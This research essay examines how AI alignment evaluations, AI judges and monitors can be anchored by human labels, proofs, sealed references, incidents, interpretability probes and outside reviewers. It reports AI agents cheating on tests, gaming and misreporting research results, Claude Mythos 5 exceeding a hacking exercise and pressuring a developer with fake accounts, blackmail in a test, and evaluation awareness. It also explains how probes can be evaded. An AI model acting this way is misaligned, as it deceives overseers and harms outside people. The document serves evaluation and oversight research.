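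The 2.4% counts only the cheating that Claude detected. If the monitors caught half of all attempts, the true rate would be nearly 5%. The researchers could estimate the share they missed by planting known examples of cheating in the records, although natural cheating might be harder to detect. The agents, the monitor that approved their code and the model that confirmed the cheating were all Opus 4.8, so if an agent treated a trick as legitimate, its monitors might too.

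Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but it says this may not be true of future models. The approval process also required each agent to describe its method before seeing any result, and the agent could not change the description afterwards. A human reviewer can therefore check whether the method did what the agent said it would, without relying on an explanation the agent wrote after it knew the score.

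### Claude's part in assessing Claude

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model helped debug the code used to evaluate it. This matters even if the model had no bad intentions. Programmers, like the physicists who measured the speed of light, tend to stop looking for errors once a result seems right, so an error that makes a model look safe could survive. Developers can reduce this risk by having someone else review every change and by running the old and new code on models with known faults.

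Older Claude models played a large part in assessing Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 4.7 summarised records of Opus 4.8's training so that Anthropic could look for worrying behaviour. Claude Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 trained only to be helpful then questioned the new model in about 2,600 sessions. Opus 4.7 also scored how well the new model followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour.

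These models come from the same developer and share much of their training, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic acknowledged that the scores could inherit Opus 4.7's biases. It pointed out that its judges barely favour work labelled as Claude's, but that test cannot reveal mistakes the models share.

Related models can still contradict one another. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model from the same family as Opus 4.8, a near-final draft of the Opus 4.8 assessment and access to some internal discussions about it. Mythos Preview found the draft mostly accurate but noted that the assessment included no test for training-gaming, in which a model behaves well during training to avoid being changed. Mythos Preview could not supply the missing test itself.

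Anthropic also compared what Opus 4.8 wrote with its internal activity. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model wrote about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Using a tool that translates internal activity into words, Anthropic estimated the rate of such reasoning at around 0.5%. The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, and the higher one includes cases that Anthropic considers harmless. But the comparison was a useful check on Opus 4.7's summaries, which covered only what Opus 4.8 wrote. Outside organisations also tested Opus 4.8, on a smaller set of scenarios than Anthropic used.

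Other developers have used similar arrangements. In December 2024 OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a training method in which a model drafts answers using the company's safety rules and a judge model, also given the rules, selects the best drafts for training. The judge later supplies rewards during reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes AI attackers that try to make a Gemini model break its policies or give unhelpful answers. Automated judges score the conversations, and the attackers use those scores to improve.

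In both cases people write the rules, which gives the judges a standard outside their own judgment. But a judge applying a rule against "dangerous" advice must still decide what is dangerous. If the judge and the trained model misread the rule in the same way, the error will remain unless a person compares the answers with the rule.

### Choosing a model by its test results

Even a good test becomes less informative when a developer uses it to decide which model to release. Developers test many versions of a model during training, try to fix the problems they find, and release a version that does well, so the released model is certain to have passed the tests. It may be well behaved in general, but it may also have learned to handle only the kinds of situation the developer tested, or to behave well whenever it recognises a test.

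Chance alone can produce a misleading pass. Suppose every version of a model misbehaves in 5% of situations, and the test has 40 situations. A given version passes all 40 with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. If the developer tests ten versions and their results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. Real versions from one training run resemble one another, so that probability would usually be lower, but fixes aimed at the 40 situations could raise it.

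After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, staff who had worked on its assessment responded to this concern. They said they had relied mainly on people and AI systems searching for new ways to make the model misbehave, rather than on a fixed list of tests. They had also left some problems without a targeted fix. For example, they did not understand why the model resorted to blackmail in one test scenario, and they decided that training it on similar scenarios would be too narrow a fix.

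These replies answer part of the objection. A search that keeps changing is harder to train against than a fixed list, and a developer that publishes a failure has not selected a model just to hide that failure. But the staff conceded that the same problem returns if a model is adjusted until the developer's best search finds nothing. They said they had not pushed Opus 4 that far. They had not deliberately set any test aside until the end, though they gave less weight to tests that had already guided training.

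One of them also argued that a deceptive Opus 4 would probably have slipped up earlier, when it was less capable. It is reasonable to treat earlier versions as evidence, but the argument is less reassuring if deception appears only late in training, or if the developer fixes each slip without finding its cause.

The staff said that the alignment tests were never meant to prove that Opus 4 was safe. Anthropic's main reason for releasing it was that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. That argument weakens as models become more capable, so release decisions then have to depend more on the alignment tests.

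A developer can preserve some of a test's value by using it rarely, or only once, after choosing the model. In the example above, the chosen version would have only a 13% chance of passing 40 new situations, however many versions the developer had tried before. If it fails, the developer will want to fix the problem, and those 40 situations will then have guided the training too, so the next version will need new ones.

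## Which independent anchors exist, and how far can each be trusted?

A developer who has used up one set of test situations can turn to other sources of correction, such as human experts, computer-checked proofs, results that no model has seen, real incidents, a model's internal activity and outside evaluators. Each can catch some mistakes that an AI judge misses, but each has its own gaps. In Brodsky's *Who watches the AI watchers?*, IBM researcher Kush Varshney calls the general problem "validating validators" and compares AI feedback loops to a microphone placed too close to a speaker.

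Four questions help to decide how good an anchor is:

1. Do its errors have different causes from those of the system and its judge?
2. Have developers avoided training or selecting the system to do well on it?
3. Can it contradict the judge, and would anyone hear about it?
4. Does it bear on the property that developers want to know about?

A second check that makes the same mistakes as the judge adds nothing, however often the two agree. The check needs different causes of error, and it must also measure the property being judged. A thermometer shares almost no causes of error with an AI judge, but its readings have no bearing on whether a model is honest.

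### Human judgment

People are the usual anchor for AI judges, and for some questions the only one, since only the user can say whether an answer was what they wanted. But people often disagree. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, its labellers agreed with each other in about 73% of comparisons. If every comparison had one right answer and the labellers erred independently, each would have been wrong about 16% of the time, and a majority of three would have been right 93% of the time. But much of the disagreement was probably about taste, where a majority vote only identifies the more common preference.

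Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the human ratings behind many AI judges may be invalid. They cite a review of twenty years of research on computer-written text, which found no shared practice for collecting ratings and many criteria that researchers had defined vaguely or not at all. A judge's correlation with human ratings may also look too high when the raters were unsure of their answers, for example because nobody had explained a subjective task properly.

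One remedy is to break a broad question into narrow ones that a written source can settle. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) did this for European regulation, using yes/no checklists based on the EU's AI Act and guidance from French regulators. On 49 cases, four small AI judges agreed with the checklist answers between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Anyone who disputes a checklist answer can check it against the regulation, which is impossible with a rating of four out of five. But Dussert's system asks a person to review only the answers on which the judges disagree, so it misses the errors they share.

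Fluent answers can also convince people of false claims. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's work. Standard training on human preferences had made the model more convincing but no more accurate, and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming problems. Human errors may at first have different causes from a model's, but training on human approval pushes a model towards errors that people don't notice.

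Some labellers use a language model to do the work. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that between 33% and 46% of workers on an online platform had used one for a paid summarising task. The study covered only 44 workers and is now old, so it doesn't establish how common the practice is today.

Copied labels make a judge look better than it is, just as labels from a related model do, even if only some workers copy. Suppose a judge rejects 30 of 100 bad outputs, and 40% of the labels come from workers who paste in verdicts from the judge's own model. Those workers mark only 12 of their 40 bad outputs as bad, while the other workers correctly mark all 60 of theirs. The judge's specificity then appears to be 30 out of 72, or 42%, instead of 30%.

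Developers can make human labels much more reliable by giving experts enough time and the relevant documents, and by not letting them use AI tools. Each label then costs more, but some uses need only a few labels. For example, the stopping rule was based on just 1% of the DAPO problems.

### Tests and proofs

A computer can check some properties without any language model. A software test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. A formal proof can cover every input its statement describes, even when there are too many to test. An eight-byte input has about 18 billion billion possible values, and a computer that tried a million a second would need more than 500,000 years to test them all.

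When a language model writes a proof, a separate program called a proof checker can test it, accepting it only if every step follows from fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it therefore doesn't matter if the model makes things up, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model will have to try again. The checker's code is small enough to be practical to verify.

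Mathematicians can trust even a very long formal proof without reading all of it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a proof that Claude wrote in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians still need to read the statement that Claude proved and check that it is Fermat's, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

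In October 2026, Anthropic and a company called Theorem applied the same approach to everyday software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any make it crash.

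EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs by Claude that the programs in 239 fuzz tests finish normally, without a crash or memory error. The proofs apply to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V processor. They don't show that the output is correct, so an image library that turned every photograph into a black square would also meet the specification. They also don't extend to programs that use the libraries in ways the tests did not, or to a real processor that differs from the model.

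A specification can also be too weak in ways that are easy to overlook. Suppose a programmer asks for a program that sorts a list but specifies only that each item in the output must be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and a proof checker would accept a proof that it does. The programmer also has to specify that the output contains the same items as the input.

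Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize part of the company's software. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who write for a company that sells verification, accept that the bugs were real. But they deny that such a run shows the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own formal model and specification. If an AI model also wrote those, the checker could miss the AI's misunderstanding of what the software should do. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about these methods but similarly notes that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

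Nobody has a formal statement of "does not deceive the user" that is as precise as Fermat's equation. Proofs are more useful for the systems around a model, such as the software that keeps agents from seeing the answers to a test. Even there, the formal description of the system has to include whatever might go wrong. A proof about the code that isolates an agent from the internet would not have prevented the incidents of 2026 if it had assumed that people had configured the code correctly.

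### A result the models had not seen

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested two AI agents against a sealed reference, meaning a known result that the system under test has had no chance to learn (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The reference was SDPO, a recently published training technique, invented by humans, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The group asked the agents to invent a training technique of their own. Neither had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of specialised processor time and no internet access. The group then measured what share of SDPO's improvement over an existing baseline each agent achieved.

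GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower, and part of its score came from practices the task did not allow. Epoch put the figure at 15% after correcting for both. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

The agents' write-ups were more favorable. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, a practice Fable 5 described in its records as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a technique has no effect and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average look 1.5 points better than the baseline. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented existing ideas as new. Someone who relied on them, or asked a similar model to grade them, could easily have concluded that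 the agents had succeeded.

Models released while Epoch was finishing its study had probably trained on the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score with a technique based partly on SDPO. Its write-up did not mention SDPO, although the model had searched the code it was given for that name. A published result can therefore serve as an unseen reference only until new models train on it.

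The comparison covered only one discovery, which Epoch chose because it had worked. Most human researchers trying to invent a training technique with the same resources would presumably fall short of SDPO too, so a score of 15% doesn't mean the agents are 15% as good as people. The comparison also measures research ability, not alignment. A version for alignment would need researchers to solve a problem and keep their solution private until the agents had finished.

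### Incidents

An incident is an unplanned anchor, and it usually involves the behaviour developers worry about. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%) the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, which it no longer does, and the model was running without the safeguards that protect released models. With so few runs, the true rate for this exercise could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

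XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one run, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could reflect better training or a greater awareness of being tested. An incident can therefore refute a claim that a model is well behaved, but a later absence of incidents is not enough to confirm one.

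People also have to notice that an incident has happened. After the first reports of AI agents reaching outside systems, Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search found three break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the search missed one set of records, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Those records contained a fourth break-in, from the previous January. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic had cited its monitoring as a reason for confidence, yet noticed the internet access only when events at OpenAI prompted a review.

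Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records. A first scan looked for signs such as web addresses and flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. The result is encouraging but doesn't rule out several more, because a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. The people who designed the search also knew about those four. And since Claude did the final review, it may have overlooked conduct that Claude models tend to regard as acceptable.

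The same problem affects any argument from a clean record. If nobody sees an incident in 3,000 independent runs, the true rate is probably below 0.1%, but only if monitors would have noticed every incident. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 0.2%. In July 2026 METR outlined the questions that an outside investigation of an incident should answer and the access that investigators might need. Such investigations let developers learn more from each incident, which matters because they cannot wait for hundreds of incidents.

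### Reading the model's internal activity

Developers can check a model by examining its internal activity, without relying on what it writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this can reveal when a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. thezvi says that evidence from their method offers some reassurance, despite finding much of Anthropic's argument for low risk weak.

But somebody, or something, has to interpret the activity. In that study, AI models did so. Simpler tools need less interpretation. A common one, called a probe, is a formula that turns the list of numbers h recording a model's activity into a single score:

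score = w·h + b

Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that the score is high for examples labelled deceptive and low for those labelled honest. The probe can only be as good as those labels. If an AI judge supplied them, the probe may reproduce the judge's mistakes, even though it uses different evidence. If researchers produced the deceptive examples by telling a model to lie, the probe may fail on deception that arises naturally, which is the same problem as with planted faults.

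Probes also become less trustworthy once developers train against them. If training penalises high scores, the model could stop deceiving, or its activity h could shift by −kw, where k is positive. That shift lowers the score by k|w|² but leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged. Because h contains thousands of numbers, information about the deception could remain in those other directions, which the probe doesn't measure. Developers can avoid this by keeping some internal measurements out of training and by confirming their findings in another way, as Anthropic did when it traced Claude's unexpected Russian replies to faulty training data.

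### Outside evaluators

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's models, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. Neither company had tuned its models to the other's private tests, so the results were more informative than more in-house testing would have been. But the companies train their models in similar ways and might overlook the same problems.

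METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

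The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the risk that misaligned models would cause serious harm. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, though it removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists undetected evaluation awareness among its limitations and includes a review by Claude. Claude's review can supplement an outside review but can't replace one, because Claude shares too much with the models under assessment.

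METR had more access, including extensive private data, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, and its disagreement was sharper. It agreed that the risk from models available in July was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact private information, but METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether any finding depended on it.

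Evaluators now have permanent places inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have nearly the same access as employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people. Anthropic gave up its veto, but it can still require redactions in a few categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. These groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

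SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It takes no cash from those companies for its evaluations but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It had about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands. Anthropic could also end the arrangement, which a bank cannot do with its regulator.

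The complaint about authority is hard to answer, because an evaluator that needs the company's permission has a reason to avoid upsetting it. METR's record on independence is better than Gyges suggests, since METR has publicly rejected Anthropic's reasoning and pointed out a counting error. Yet in all three reviews it accepted that the risk was low or very low. This could be because the risk was low, or because the reviewers were reluctant to pursue their objections fully. Reviews by evaluators with different funders and no social ties to the company would help show which explanation is right. Those evaluators would still need AI tools to read millions of records, so they should also check that their tools don't share the blind spots of the model under review.

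### Can "aligned" have a unit?

If two evaluators reach different conclusions about a model, they may have found different behaviour or just used different tests. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, wants repeatable tests as well as access. Some groundwork exists. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI institutes tried joint testing on one model, Llama 3.1 405B. In January 2026 NIST published a draft guide to choosing, running and reporting automated tests of language models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the risks from AI agents inside four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, over the same four weeks.

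The available tests vary in quality. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had recently reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked enough information to decide on the other four.

Even a sound test needs a reference, and the insulin standard may be a useful model for one. In the early 1920s researchers measured a dose of insulin by how far it lowered a rabbit's blood sugar. Rabbits vary, so laboratories got different results. In 1925 an international body adopted one batch of dried insulin as the standard and defined the unit as the activity of an eighth of a milligram of it. A laboratory could then compare a new batch with the standard on similar rabbits, which cancelled out most of the variation.

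A frozen AI model with a known habit, such as agreeing with users' mistakes, could serve the same purpose as that batch. Suppose one laboratory's strict judge finds the habit in 30% of the frozen model's answers and 15% of a new model's, while another laboratory's lenient judge finds it in 20% and 10%. The raw figures differ, but both laboratories would report that the new model shows the habit half as often as the frozen one. As with corrected pass rates, the comparison fails if a judge shares more errors with one model than with the other.

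Institutes would have to guard such references more carefully than a batch of insulin, because developers could train on them once they became public. They could keep one set of cases private and use it rarely, much as the BIPM limits its use of three of its twelve metal weights. They would also need to test whether models with worse scores cause more trouble in use. Chehbouni and colleagues note that researchers have mostly validated AI judges by showing that their scores correlate with existing measures, and they list predictive validity as a separate requirement.

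None of this provides a unit for measuring alignment. Anthropic's definition, which thezvi quotes, treats misalignment as a "latent property" of a computation inside a model, which need not be visible to anyone. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and if a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for Claude.

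The reasonable person with full understanding is an idealisation, like the caesium atom at absolute zero in the definition of the second. Physicists can correct their clocks for temperature, but nobody can calculate how a labeller's verdict would change with full understanding. Reasonable people also disagree, and a definition based on a company's own principles gives each company a different reference. thezvi would widen the definition to cover other developers' rules, which would let those developers use it but wouldn't make the results comparable.

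Combining several behaviours into one number also requires deciding how much each behaviour matters. If a new version of a model flatters users half as often but deceives them twice as often, whether it has become more aligned depends on how much worse deception is than flattery, which no measurement can settle. Laboratories can agree on units for particular habits under stated conditions, but people still have to choose and defend the weight given to each.

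| Anchor | Different causes of error? | Free from optimisation? | Able to contradict the judge? | Relevant to alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert human labels | Mostly, unless labellers use AI or fluent answers mislead them | No, if training rewards human approval | Yes, on the cases people see | Yes, if the question is clear |
| Software tests and proofs | Yes, if people check the specification | Proofs resist it better than tests, but a model can exploit a weak specification | Yes | Mainly for the software around a model |
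| Sealed references | Yes | Only until models train on them | Yes | So far they measure research ability |
| Incidents | Yes, though AI tools may help to find them | Largely, until developers train on them | Yes, if someone notices | Very, but they come late and seldom |
| Internal activity | Partly, because models often write or score the interpretations | Only if developers keep it out of training | Yes | Potentially very |
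| Outside evaluators | Partly, since they may use similar tests and AI tools | More than in-house tests, if their tests stay private | Yes, within limits on access and publication | Yes |
| Shared reference tests | Depends on who wrote and labelled them | Only while the cases stay private | Yes, if laboratories publish their disagreements | For particular habits, not for "aligned" as a whole |
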